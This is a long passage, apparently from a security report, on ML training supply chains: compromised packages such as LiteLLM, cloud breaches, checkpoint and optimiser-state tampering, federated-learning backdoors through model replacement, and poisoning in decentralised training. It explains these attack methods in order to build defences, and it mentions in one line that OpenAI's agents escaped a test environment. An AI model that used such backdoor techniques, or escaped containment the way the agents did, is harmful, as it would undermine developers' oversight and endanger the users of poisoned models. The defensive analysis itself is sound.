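Developers should run behavioural tests before and after every training run, using questions kept out of the training data. The tests should include prompts that resemble the new data, because general questions are not enough. Eight models fine-tuned on the insecure code dataset averaged zero on the eight questions that most studies of emergent misalignment use, yet Domingues and colleagues found a clear increase in discrimination. For agents, the tests should also record everything the agent sends out. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used 150 fine-tuned checkpoints to examine whether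 safety scores are repeatable, which is a reason to run each test several times before trusting a small change.

Someone also has to act on the results. Futurism reports that OpenAI's expert testers had raised concerns about the flattering GPT-4o before its release.

Rollback worked quickly in that case because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had the earlier version. The hospital software firm would have to get every hospital to reinstall the old model. It would also need a record of which doctors' corrections went into each version, or the next version could learn the same fault.

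Keeping only recent checkpoints may not be enough to recover from poisoning. OpenAI's service saves only the checkpoints from the last three passes over the data. In the sentiment attack by Wan and colleagues, the error rate rose from 21.4% after two passes to 92.8% after ten. A customer with a similar ten-pass run would have lost the early checkpoints that the poison had barely affected.

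## Training code, dependencies, clusters and checkpoints

Someone training a model on clean data still relies on other people's code, rented machines and the passwords that connect them. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helps only if nobody has tampered with the saved copy or the software that loads it.

### How the parts of a training job connect

An engineer starts a training run by sending a job to a scheduler, which assigns work to the machines in a cluster. Each machine loads a container image, a bundle of the training code and the libraries it uses. A build system assembled the image earlier, using a package manager to fetch the libraries from a public index. Python programmers mostly use pip and the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can publish. During the run, the job reads data from one storage bucket (an online store for large files), writes checkpoints to another and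 records its progress in a log.

Each of these connections needs a credential, such as a password or an access key. Engineers often supply credentials as environment variables, settings a program receives when it starts. All the code in the program can read them, so a small library that formats dates may have access to the key for the training data. Credentials also end up in unintended places. In March 2026, LiteLLM, the open-source library behind the Mercor breach, had a bug that could copy users' access keys into logs.

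### Packages that carry malware

In late 2022, an attacker got malware into the nightly version of PyTorch, a daily build for testing the latest changes. The nightly version needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own index. The attacker published a different package with the same name on PyPI. Smith and Ingram explain that pip prefers the PyPI copy when a user adds a second index, so it installed the attacker's package. The malware collected usernames, network addresses, environment variables and files from the user's home directory, and sent them to the attacker.

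An attacker can use this technique, called dependency confusion, without breaking into PyTorch or stealing a password. A trainer can prevent it by configuring the package manager to fetch each package only from a specified index.

TeamPCP attacked LiteLLM in March 2026 through Trivy, an open-source security tool that checks software for known flaws. The group had first compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's automated systems then downloaded the bad copy, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*. On 24 March the attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they seem to have bypassed the project's normal release process and uploaded both directly to PyPI.

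One compromised version of LiteLLM ran its malware when a program loaded the library's server component. The other ran it every time Python started on the machine, so even a training script that never used LiteLLM would have triggered it if the library was installed alongside. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* notes that this second version passed pip's hash check. The hash was correct because the attackers had released the version with the publisher's own credentials.

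The two versions were probably available for about three hours. LiteLLM warned everyone who had installed the library at or after 10:39 that morning, and Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38 UTC. G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) gives a shorter period of about 40 minutes.

A few hours is enough to reach many victims when automated systems install the newest version of a popular package without human approval. Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd* (2026) reports that LiteLLM was present in 36% of cloud environments in the security company's data. In August, two other security firms said the attackers had collected credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, including Cisco, Samsung and the London Stock Exchange Group. The researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys and found they still worked nearly five months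 after the attack, although their owner insisted it had replaced them.

In May 2026, a separate campaign put malware into more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including the package that the French AI company Mistral provides for using its models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly instead of installing the package. Removing dependencies a program hardly needs is an underrated defence, because it works even against malware that nobody can detect.

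Trainers can also pin the exact version and hash of every package they install. The hospital software firm should extend its list of pinned versions to the packages that the listed ones depend on. Pinning would have protected anyone who already had a clean copy of LiteLLM, at least until their next upgrade.

A firm that refused to install any release less than a week old would have avoided both of the malicious March versions and the one in October, all of which PyPI blocked within hours. Such a rule needs an exception for urgent security fixes, and it wouldn't stop malware that went unnoticed for more than a week. Some firms keep their own copy of approved packages so that training machines never contact PyPI. That copy needs protection too, since OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment through a flaw in software that supplied their packages.

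### When the build system itself publishes the malware

LiteLLM strengthened its security after March, but in October an attacker took over its release process. The project's own investigation, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), traces the attack to a mistake in May.

On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public code repository that exposed the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The team soon noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used it to enter the agent system, which held an access token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The token belonged to the owner of the project's GitHub organisation, so the attacker could do almost anything the owner could. GitHub did not ask for a second proof of identity because the owner had already given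 one when creating the token.

The attacker then ran jobs on the build system to steal more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers. Next, the attacker set out to make the release software fetch its code from a malicious repository. The project's approval rules prevented this, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn them off.

Publishing a release normally also required approval from an account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to get fixes out faster, so one engineer could now start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. LiteLLM's own system then built, signed and published version 1.107.0 with the malware inside.

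The release appeared on 21 October at about 11:40 UTC, and PyPI blocked it by 13:23. LiteLLM took until 14:20 to remove the infected container images because it had to wake the people with access to them. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the "latest" label pointed to an infected image in the meantime. A team that pulled that image by its label would have received malware without choosing to upgrade.

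Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). That is roughly 470 a minute. One automated system can download the same package many times, so this is not a count of victims. Like one of the March versions, the malware ran whenever Python started. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), describes how it stole credentials and could also load further code from the attacker. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon logins could access. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through this release.

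Several controls failed here, but the most important failure was forgetting to cancel the master key. Removing a key from a public page doesn't disable copies that people have already made. If the master key had expired after 30 days, it would have been useless by October anyway. The GitHub token should also have given the agent system access only to the repositories it needed.

The same kind of attack could have hit TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework. Smith and Ingram cite Khan and Stawinski (2024), who found mistakes in the setup of its build system that would have let an attacker take over build machines and create malicious releases. Smith and Ingram report no attack that used these mistakes. Build machines are attractive targets because they often test code that contributors have just proposed by running it. The machines that run these tests should therefore have no access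 to the credentials for publishing a release.

### Rented machines and shared storage

Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. On 6 October it found that someone had used its internal credentials to read the environment variables of customers' evaluation jobs, which contained access keys. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the company at first had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. On 9 November Fireworks said that the attacker had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete models in a limited number of accounts. "Incomplete models" could mean parts of finished models or copies saved during training.

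The second breach came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. On 24 October the attacker gained access to those machines and ran an unauthorised workload, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter put the total at tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Even a customer that had carefully checked Fireworks' security might not have known about the cloud provider.

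Three of Fireworks' customers have described what happened to them:

| Customer | What the attacker reached | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Driving licence data in storage that Uber had set up for Fireworks | Uber cut the connection two days after the access |
| Cursor, a maker of coding software | A bucket of recordings of coding agents, some with passwords in them | Cursor's extension store served a tampered extension for about 11 hours |
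| Notion, a maker of office software | Chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of customers' workspaces | Notion stopped using Fireworks and deleted its data there |

The figure for Notion comes from *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026). David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three incidents.

Cursor's case is the most instructive for trainers because recordings used to train new agents include whatever the original agent saw, such as a password in a configuration file. Anyone who can read the training data can use the password elsewhere. Removing credentials before storing the recordings prevents this and keeps the model from memorising the credentials.

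Uber's alerts never went off, because the attacker used valid credentials belonging to Fireworks. David recommends making each vendor's key work only from the vendor's own network. That would stop a thief who used the key from elsewhere, but not one already inside the vendor's machines, as the attacker was on 24 October. Combining the restriction with keys that expire is safer. If the hospital firm rented machines for fine-tuning, it could issue a key that reads only the notes for that job and stops working when the job ends.

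### Insiders and people with an insider's access

An employee can interfere with training without stealing credentials. The October attack on LiteLLM shows how much one powerful account can do, whether an intruder or its owner is using it. The approval rules worked only against accounts that couldn't change them. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the owner's token would also have been enough to remove the requirement for a second person to approve a release.

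A training team has the same problem if one administrator controls the cluster, the storage and the logs. Requiring two people to approve a change is of little use if either of them can switch off the requirement alone. Changes to the approval rules should also require two people, and should send an alert to someone who cannot delete it.

Sabotage can also look like an ordinary training failure. Large training runs often crash or become unstable without an attack, and engineers who see a model learning slowly will first suspect the data or the learning rate. A saboteur could make small changes at irregular intervals and let colleagues waste weeks on the wrong explanation. To investigate, a team needs a log that the people running the job cannot edit, showing who changed which settings and when.

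### Code that changes a model as it trains

Malware on a training machine could alter the model being trained. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built an example and disguised it as an extension for ONNX Runtime, which makes models run and train faster. Such extensions have legitimate access to the calculations because copying the data to an isolated program would slow training.

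The malicious extension acts after the software calculates the gradients and before the optimiser uses them. In one attack, an outside partner adds a poisoned picture with an invisible mark to the training data. When the extension detects the mark, it enlarges the gradient from that picture and feeds the picture into later batches. A single poisoned picture produced an attack success rate above 97% on three standard image datasets. This is consistent with the finding that an ordinary attack on a language model needs a few hundred documents, because here the extension amplified the poisoned picture's effect on training.

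Another version hid the training recipe, including the learning rate and batch size, in the finished weights. The partner could recover it exactly in all 19 combinations of model and dataset tested. Cutting the training server off from the internet would not prevent this theft, just as it would not with base models that record fine-tuning data.

Five malware scanners raised no alarm, which is not very surprising because their public rules don't cover this kind of program. A signature on the extension wouldn't help either, because it would show who published the code but not what the code does to gradients. However, an extension's access varies a lot between frameworks. It is widest in ONNX Runtime's training software and narrower in PyTorch, where the attacker would have to attach code to particular parts of the model. The attack was a laboratory demonstration, and Rahaman and colleagues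 don't report finding such a program in use.

### Changes to a saved checkpoint

Anyone with write access to the storage that holds a checkpoint between stages could replace the weights with a slightly altered version. If the altered model performs normally on the usual tests, the team handling the next stage has no reason to look further.

An attacker could also leave the weights alone and change the optimiser's state. Adam, a widely used optimiser, stores two running averages for each weight: *m*, the average of recent gradients, and *v*, the average of their squares. At each step, it moves the weight by approximately

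−*ηm*/√*v*,

where *η* is the learning rate. With common settings, Adam keeps 90% of the old *m* at each step. Suppose an attacker adds an amount *M* to the saved *m*. The first step after the restart then moves the weight by an extra 0.9*ηM*/√*v*, the second by an extra 0.81*ηM*/√*v*, and so on. If *v* stays about the same, the total extra movement has the size

(*ηM*/√*v*)(0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 9*ηM*/√*v*.

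The attacker can therefore pick a change for each weight and calculate the *M* that produces it. The weights would match their hash when training resumed, and 99% of the change would take effect over the next 44 steps. Further training might undo some of it, and an engineer who plotted the values of *m* might notice that some were far too large. None of the incidents above involved this attack, but it shows why hashing only the weights is inadequate.

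Attackers can also exploit the order of the training data. Training software often shuffles the data using a saved random seed and records its position in the shuffled data. Someone who changes either value can make the model skip some examples or see others twice. An attacker who has already poisoned the data could move the poisoned examples to the end of the run, leaving less clean training afterwards to weaken a backdoor.

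Mixture settings are even easier to change, because they are usually a few numbers in a text file. Suppose a small source contains 50 poisoned documents. Changing its repeat count from 1 to 5 would raise the number of poisoned documents processed in training from 50 to 250, counting repeats, and every document would still match its hash. The repetition would probably help the attacker, though five passes over 50 documents may not work as well as one pass over 250 different ones.

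| Control | What it would catch | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Edited or replaced weights | Changes to the optimiser's state, data order or mixture |
| Hash of everything needed to restart | Any change to the saved files | Tampering before the job saved them |
| Write-once storage | Attempts to overwrite or delete a checkpoint | A bad checkpoint saved under a new name |
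| Restricted roles | Edits by people and programs that only need to read | Actions by an administrator, or by someone with the administrator's credentials |
| Repeating part of the run | Tampering during training, even if all the hashes match | Tiny changes, or tampering by infected software that the repeat also uses |

Hashing a checkpoint takes little compute, but the team must store the hashes where the training job cannot write. Otherwise, an attacker who replaces a checkpoint can replace its hash too. The restart instructions should identify one exact checkpoint by its hash. If they specify "the latest" instead, an attacker can save a bad file under a new name and wait for someone to load it. LiteLLM's "latest" label led to an infected image in a similar way.

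For write-once storage, the training job needs permission to create new checkpoints but not to change old ones. Keeping every checkpoint of a large model is expensive, so a team could permanently keep those from the end of each stage and delete most of the others after a few months. It would still have clean copies to return to if it discovered an attack late.

A team can repeat part of a run by training from one checkpoint to the next with the same data and settings, then comparing the result with the saved checkpoint. This can reveal tampering that happened before the job saved the later checkpoint. The repeat should use a separately built copy of the software, because a malicious extension in the original copy may make the same changes again.

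Repeated training runs are hard to interpret because two runs may give different results even without tampering. Computers round numbers, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and specialised chips don't always add numbers in the same order. These differences then grow as training continues. Software settings that force a fixed order can prevent much of this variation, though they usually slow training somewhat. Without them, the team has to decide how much difference is normal, and an attacker can try to keep the effects of tampering below that level.

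Random checks are also unlikely to find a single change. If a team divided Olmo 3's 45 days of pretraining into 100 equal parts, repeating five would take about 5% of the original computing time and have a 5% chance of including the part that someone tampered with. Repeats are more useful after an intrusion, when the team knows roughly which days to examine. For routine protection, checking the full hash at every restart is a much better use of money.

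### Why theft dominates the known cases

The confirmed harm in these incidents was mostly stolen credentials, stolen data and unauthorised use of computers. The attackers tampered with software packages and a coding extension, but none of these accounts includes a covert change to a released model. Hugging Face also found no tampering with its public models after its breach. Perhaps attackers rarely want to change models, or victims rarely notice the changes.

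Trend Micro, a security company, found that TeamPCP's March campaign did not specifically target AI systems and reached LiteLLM through its tools. In October, Jensen and Wang saw the intruder concentrate on keys for using AI models. Fireworks linked its first breach to a group that sells stolen access to language models, a crime known as LLMjacking. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes investigators at Google who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and as much as $1 million in total at some organisations. Criminals can sell stolen access immediately, whereas they earn nothing from a backdoored model until someone deploys it and they find a way to profit.

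But theft is also much easier to discover, because the victim receives a huge bill or finds its data for sale. A covert change to a model produces no such evidence, and an attacker would normally design it to pass the developer's tests. Nobody knows how often victims notice covert changes, but if they noticed 5% of them, there would be a 36% chance that 20 changes had all gone unnoticed. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that no covert changes have been made.

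For criminals who want quick money, their aims seem to be the better explanation. The known cases are much weaker evidence about a state or competitor that could wait, because such an attacker would avoid the behaviour that exposed these thefts. The October malware could load further code, so the same access might have been enough to change a dataset or a checkpoint.

Companies could make this evidence more informative by saying, after a breach, whether anyone has checked the training data and checkpoints the intruder was able to change against hashes stored elsewhere. Fireworks' customers have reason to ask whether this was done, since the attacker reached datasets and incomplete models.

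## Federated and decentralised training with untrusted participants

A company that rents machines still chooses the software they run, but some projects let outsiders do part of the training on computers that only the outsiders control. An attacker can then supply gradients or finished weights, which influence a model much more directly than data does.

### Federated averaging

In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the change in the weights. A phone company can use this to train a keyboard's next-word predictor without collecting what people type. The hospital software firm could use it to train on notes that never leave the hospitals.

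At the start of each round, the server sends the current weights *G* to a random group drawn from the *n* participants. Participant *i* trains on its own data, ends up with weights *L*_i and returns the difference. The server then calculates the new weights:

*G*′ = *G* + (*η*/*n*) Σ (*L*_i − *G*).

The sum covers every participant in the round, and *η* controls how far the model moves. If all *n* take part and *η* is 1, the model moves by the plain average of their updates.

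### How one participant can replace the average

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed that a single participant can replace the shared model with a backdoored one, which they call model replacement. Suppose there are 100 participants, *η* is 1, and one of the model's weights is 0.50. An attacker has trained a backdoored copy in which that weight is 0.80. If the attacker sends the true difference of 0.30, the average moves by only 0.003. If the attacker multiplies the difference by 100 and sends 30, the average moves by 0.30 and the weight becomes 0.80.

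Doing this for every weight replaces the whole model with the attacker's copy. When training is nearly finished, the other 99 updates mostly cancel each other out, so they hardly interfere.

In one experiment, 100 participants trained an image classifier, with ten in each round. After a single malicious update, the model labelled certain cars, such as those with racing stripes, as birds almost every time, while its accuracy on other pictures did not change. Ordinary data poisoning by one participant in one round failed to create this backdoor. The backdoor from the malicious update faded over later rounds.

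A second experiment treated about 80,000 Reddit users as separate participants in training a word predictor. An attacker who controlled eight of them could make the model complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word about half the time. Data poisoning needed far more participants for a similar effect, though the paper gives inconsistent figures of 400 participants and 2.5% of participants, which would be about 2,000.

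The server can limit the damage by shrinking any update longer than some limit *S*, multiplying it by

min(1, *S*/‖*L*_i − *G*‖).

If the limit in the example were 1, the attacker's 30 would become 1 and the weight would move by 0.01. The attacker would need 30 participants, or many rounds, to move it by the full 0.30. In a real model the limit applies to the length of the whole update, so an attacker can still concentrate the allowed change on the few weights that matter most for the backdoor.

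Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested such limits, combined with random noise, in rounds of 1,000 participants. The attack still worked for some sentences when the attacker controlled at least 50 of the participants. Limits tight enough to stop it also made the model much worse at its ordinary task.

### Krum and the trimmed mean

Other defences replace the average with a calculation that a few extreme updates cannot dominate. Suppose six honest participants send updates of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.8 for one weight, and two attackers send 30 each.

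The server assumes that at most *f* of the *n* participants are attackers, and Krum's guarantee requires *n* to be greater than 2*f* + 2. The server measures the distance between every pair of updates and adds up each update's distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours. It keeps only the update with the lowest total and discards the rest. With *n* = 8 and *f* = 2, each total covers four neighbours. The update 1.0 has the lowest total, 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8, while each attacker's total is 85.8.

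The trimmed mean, which Yin and colleagues analysed in 2018, works on each weight separately. The server sorts the values, drops the *f* highest and the *f* lowest, and averages the rest. This requires *f* to be at least the actual number of attackers and less than half of *n*. Here it leaves 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.8, which average 1.3. With three attackers and *f* still set to 2, one value of 30 would remain and the average would be above 8.

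| Rule | Result if both attackers send 30 | Result if both send 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 8.35 | 1.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The average of the six honest updates is 1.13, so both rules come close. But the attackers shift the trimmed mean just as far by sending 1.8, which an honest participant also sent. Such small shifts can add up over many weights and rounds.

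Krum has a worse problem, because an attacker can aim for the middle of the submitted updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that honest updates were widely scattered in a round of 1,000 participants, so an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of the participants could submit a backdoored model very close to the current one and have a high chance of Krum selecting it. The server would then adopt that model whole, so the attacker wouldn't need to scale up the update.

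### Honest outliers and hidden updates

These rules work best when participants' data is similar, but federated learning exists largely to use data that differs. Suppose ten hospitals train the discharge-summary model together and one is a children's hospital. Its notes contain different doses and diagnoses, so its updates will differ from those of the other nine. Krum will rarely choose them, and the trimmed mean will drop many of their values. Even without an attack, the finished model may then be unreliable for children.

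Accuracy can fall considerably even in less extreme cases. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their word predictor with a median instead of the average and no attacker present, its accuracy fell from 19.3% to 16.2%. The most any model achieves on this task is about 20%.

An attacker can also train an update to look normal. The method in the paper minimises

*αL*_class + (1 − *α*)*L*_ano,

where *L*_class measures errors on both the ordinary task and the backdoor, *L*_ano measures how suspicious the update would look to the server's detector, and *α* sets the balance. The wide spread of honest updates gives the attacker plenty of room.

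The server often cannot inspect individual updates. An update can reveal the data used to compute it, so many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. These numbers cancel in the sum, but each update looks random on its own. The server therefore can't see that one participant sent 30, or find out later which one did.

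In 2018 Bagdasaryan and colleagues called detecting anomalies without breaking this privacy a difficult open problem. For the ten hospitals, I would not treat the choice between privacy and anomaly detection as purely technical.

The hospitals have to decide whether they are more worried about the server's operator snooping on their updates or about a hostile member. If they trust the operator, giving up secure aggregation lets the operator check which hospital sent each update.

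*FedSurrogate* (2026) describes a defence for systems where the server can see the updates. When the server flags a participant as malicious, it replaces only the layers where a backdoor signal is concentrated, using the same layers from the trusted participant with the most similar weights. It keeps the flagged participant's other layers. A false alarm should therefore harm the children's hospital less than exclusion would, though the hospital would still lose its influence on the most important layers.

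### The dispute over realism

*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), by Shejwalkar and colleagues, argues that real federated systems are much harder to poison than most papers suggest, because an attacker would control very few participants. It focuses on attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy and finds that simple defences with low overhead are usually enough.

Arithmetic supports this for large systems. Suppose an attacker controls 1,000 of a million phones and each round uses 1,000 phones. On average, one phone per round will be the attacker's, and the chance of having 50 (5%) in the same round is practically zero. To average 50 per round, the attacker would need about 50,000 phones.

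The argument is weaker for backdoors, which don't change overall accuracy. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) found that limiting the size of participants' updates and adding a little noise reduced backdoors without hurting the model's performance. In response, *Attack of the Tails* (2020) proposed backdoors triggered by rare inputs. Honest participants seldom have such inputs in their data, so their updates seldom correct the backdoor. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) strengthened the attack by having the attacker anticipate other participants' updates, so that those updates erase less of the backdoor.

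*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but "less realistic in practical federated learning systems". It also describes a slower attack, in which several malicious participants submit backdoored updates over many rounds.

Both sides are probably right about different systems. A keyboard model with millions of users and a sensible limit on the size of each update is a poor target. With ten hospitals, an intruder in one of them controls 10% of the updates in every round, so the hospitals can't rely on the number of participants to dilute an attack.

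### Strangers who only write answers

Some groups now train large language models over the internet with help from volunteers or paid strangers. The security risks depend mainly on whether these participants compute weight updates or only generate training text.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a cautious arrangement. Prime Intellect, a decentralised training company, used reinforcement learning to improve a model with 32 billion weights. Its own trusted machines calculated all the gradients, while strangers' computers ran the current model on mathematics and programming tasks and sent back the answers. Generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much computing as the training.

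An untrusted worker might save money by running a smaller model. To detect this, the project uses TOPLOC, which records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations every 32 tokens as the worker generates text. A trusted validator then runs the finished text through the correct model and compares fingerprints. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the validator can process all the tokens at once. The comparison allows for small rounding differences between chips but still detects a different or compressed model.

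A worker could still let a small model write the answer and then run the large one over it to get the right fingerprint. Validators therefore also check how likely the large model was to choose each token, since a small model's text contains many choices that the large one would rarely make. Other checks cover cheaper tricks:

| Possible cheating | Check |
|---|---|
| Stopping an answer early | The answer must reach the maximum length, or the model must have given its ending a probability above 10% |
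| Choosing easy tasks | A formula based on the worker's address and the step number assigns the tasks |
| Reporting absurd rewards | Rewards must fall within set bounds |
| Sending a file that crashes the trainer | The file must have the expected format |

Validators check a random sample of the work, and a worker whose file fails is fined and expelled.

These checks show that the right model probably wrote the text, but they are weaker evidence that the rewards are correct. Workers ran the tests on the model's programs themselves, and a false report that a program had passed would be within the bounds. A worker could also generate 50 answers with the correct model and send only the one it preferred, and each token in that answer would look genuine.

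### Attacks through shared answers

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested the effects of dishonest answers in a system where every participant trains its own copy of the model and shares its answers with the others. The tests used four participants, one of them malicious, and models with 1.5 billion weights.

Like poisoned tasks from vendors, the attack exploits a scoring program that checks only the format and the final result. Here the tasks are clean, but training reinforces every token in a successful answer equally. If the attacker adds a strange sentence to a correct solution, the honest participants' models learn the sentence along with the mathematics.

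| What the attacker taught | Result without a defence | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the reasoning | Almost 100% of answers within 40 steps | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| That 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% | Failed | Stopped it after about 50 steps |
| Use of the attacker's code library | Just over 50% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Failed | Failed |

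The token check rejects an answer if any token was not among the model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. "5" is apparently a likely enough mistake to pass. The long answers pass because the model did generate them. The attacker asked for 80 answers to each question and submitted the longest one with the highest reward.

The judge is a separate language model that looks for errors and malicious content. A judge with 14 billion parameters, instructed to reason first, accepted only 3.75% of answers containing the planted phrase, but it also rejected about a quarter of good solutions. A judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of good solutions and 37% of answers containing the phrase. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models focus on the mathematics and ignore irrelevant additions.

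Hiding the correct results from participants does not help much, because an attacker can solve each problem several times and use the most common result. Who chooses the questions matters more. The phrase attack failed at very low rates of malicious participation when all participants answered the same questions. The arithmetic attack lost little of its strength when participants chose their own, because the attacker supplied every answer to its own questions.

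None of these attackers tried to evade the defences, so the results are probably optimistic. A stronger defence would fix the random numbers used to generate each answer. Each participant would then have only one valid answer to each question, which anyone could reproduce. They could no longer generate 80 answers and submit the longest. But this requires different machines to produce exactly the same results, which is difficult when participants use their own hardware.

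### Strangers who change the weights

In pretraining, untrusted participants usually have to compute updates themselves. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone with suitable hardware could help train. The model processed about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, compressed the resulting weight changes more than 146-fold and uploaded them for the others to average.

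A program called Gauntlet decides which updates count. It applies an update to the model and measures whether predictions improve on a small batch of text. It also compares the improvement on the text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. A participant whose update helps more with the other text gets a negative score, because it probably copied someone else's work or skipped its own. Gauntlet also scales updates relative to their median size, so a participant can't gain influence by multiplying an update by 100.

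A backdoored update can pass all of these checks if it also improves ordinary predictions, because the test batch will almost never contain the trigger. The small number of participants makes this more worrying. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) gives a figure of about 20, while TAO Daily's *Templar’s Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed* reports more than 70. The first figure may count only those active at one time. With 20 updates of equal size, each participant would supply 5% of every change to the model, and one who stayed for the whole run would have thousands of chances to submit a backdoored update.

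The price of taking part deters casual attackers, but a competitor or a state could easily afford it. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* estimates that a Covenant participant needed hardware costing about $50 an hour, or $1,200 a day.

Macrocosmos, a rival developer, spreads each copy of its model over many cheaper machines. Its Orion-100B run trained a model with 100 billion weights on 48 chips in five US data centres. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* called it the largest decentralised run announced so far. At the prices given there, each copy took about 16 chips, so there would have been only three copies to compare, too few for Krum, which needs at least five updates to tolerate one attacker.

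*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) reports a smaller run with many more outsiders. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, helped train an 8.6-billion-parameter model. The organiser, Pluralis, divided the model into seven stages, kept the first and last, and let contributors work only on the ones in between. Only Pluralis's own machines averaged the weights.

This limits what one contributor can see and disrupt, but contributors still compute gradients and send weights to be averaged. The system gives more influence to machines that have processed more examples, and each machine reports its own count. If nobody verified these counts, a dishonest contributor could inflate its own to gain influence, much as in model replacement. Pluralis checks contributors' software when they join, which should prevent simple versions of this attack. Machines also shut themselves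 down after certain errors, but this protects only against accidental faults.

### Honest work on poisoned data

Even perfect checks on participants would not make the model safe. Covenant-72B and the Pluralis model were both trained on filtered web text. If a few hundred poisoned pages got through the filters, honest participants would compute correct gradients from them, and those gradients would pass every check. Proofs that cover a whole training run would not catch the poisoned pages either.

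Organisers can still make it harder for participants to attack. They can repeat a random share of each participant's work on trusted machines, though spot checks will rarely catch someone who cheats only once. They can also finish training on their own machines. In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, backdoors planted early tended to disappear quickly, while those planted near the end lasted, so this would keep participants from attacking when a backdoor is most likely to last.

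## Signatures, bills of materials and proofs of provenance

Anyone who downloads a finished model has to trust the developer's account of how it was made, unless the model comes with records that an outsider can check. The main kinds of record are hashes, signatures, attestations and bills of materials. The hospital software firm could send all four with its discharge-summary model, and each would stop different attacks.

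### Four records for one model

A hospital that downloads a model from a firm can use a hash to check that the model has not changed since the firm calculated the hash. But an attacker who can replace the model on the firm's download server can probably also replace a hash published beside it.

A signature on the hash solves this, because the attacker would also need the firm's signing key. The hospital can also see from the signature who vouched for the file. A signature does not help if an attacker takes over the firm's release system, as in the second LiteLLM attack in October 2026, when the project's own system signed the malicious version 1.107.0.

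An attestation is a signed statement about how someone produced a file. The firm's training system could use one to record the settings and the hashes of the base model, the notes, the software and the result. If an insider swapped the weights between fine-tuning and compression, the hash recorded after fine-tuning would not match the hash recorded before compression. However, an administrator who controls the training machine could make it list the approved dataset in the attestation while it trained on a different one.

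A bill of materials lists the base model, the notes, the labelling vendor, the model that wrote the rare-disease examples and every software package. If a package turns out to be malicious, the firm can use the list to quickly find every version of its model that depended on it, though the list does not block any attack.

None of these records would expose a labeller who leaves out penicillin allergies. The notes would have the right hash, the attestation would correctly record that the firm had trained on them, and the firm would sign the poisoned model in good faith.

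### Signing in practice

Publishers have traditionally had to guard a signing key for years. Sigstore, a free service for open-source software, removes this need by using short-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a Google account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties this identity to a new key. The publisher signs the file and deletes the key. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that people can add to but not erase. Publishers can watch the log for signatures they did not make, and users can check that they have the same version as everyone else.

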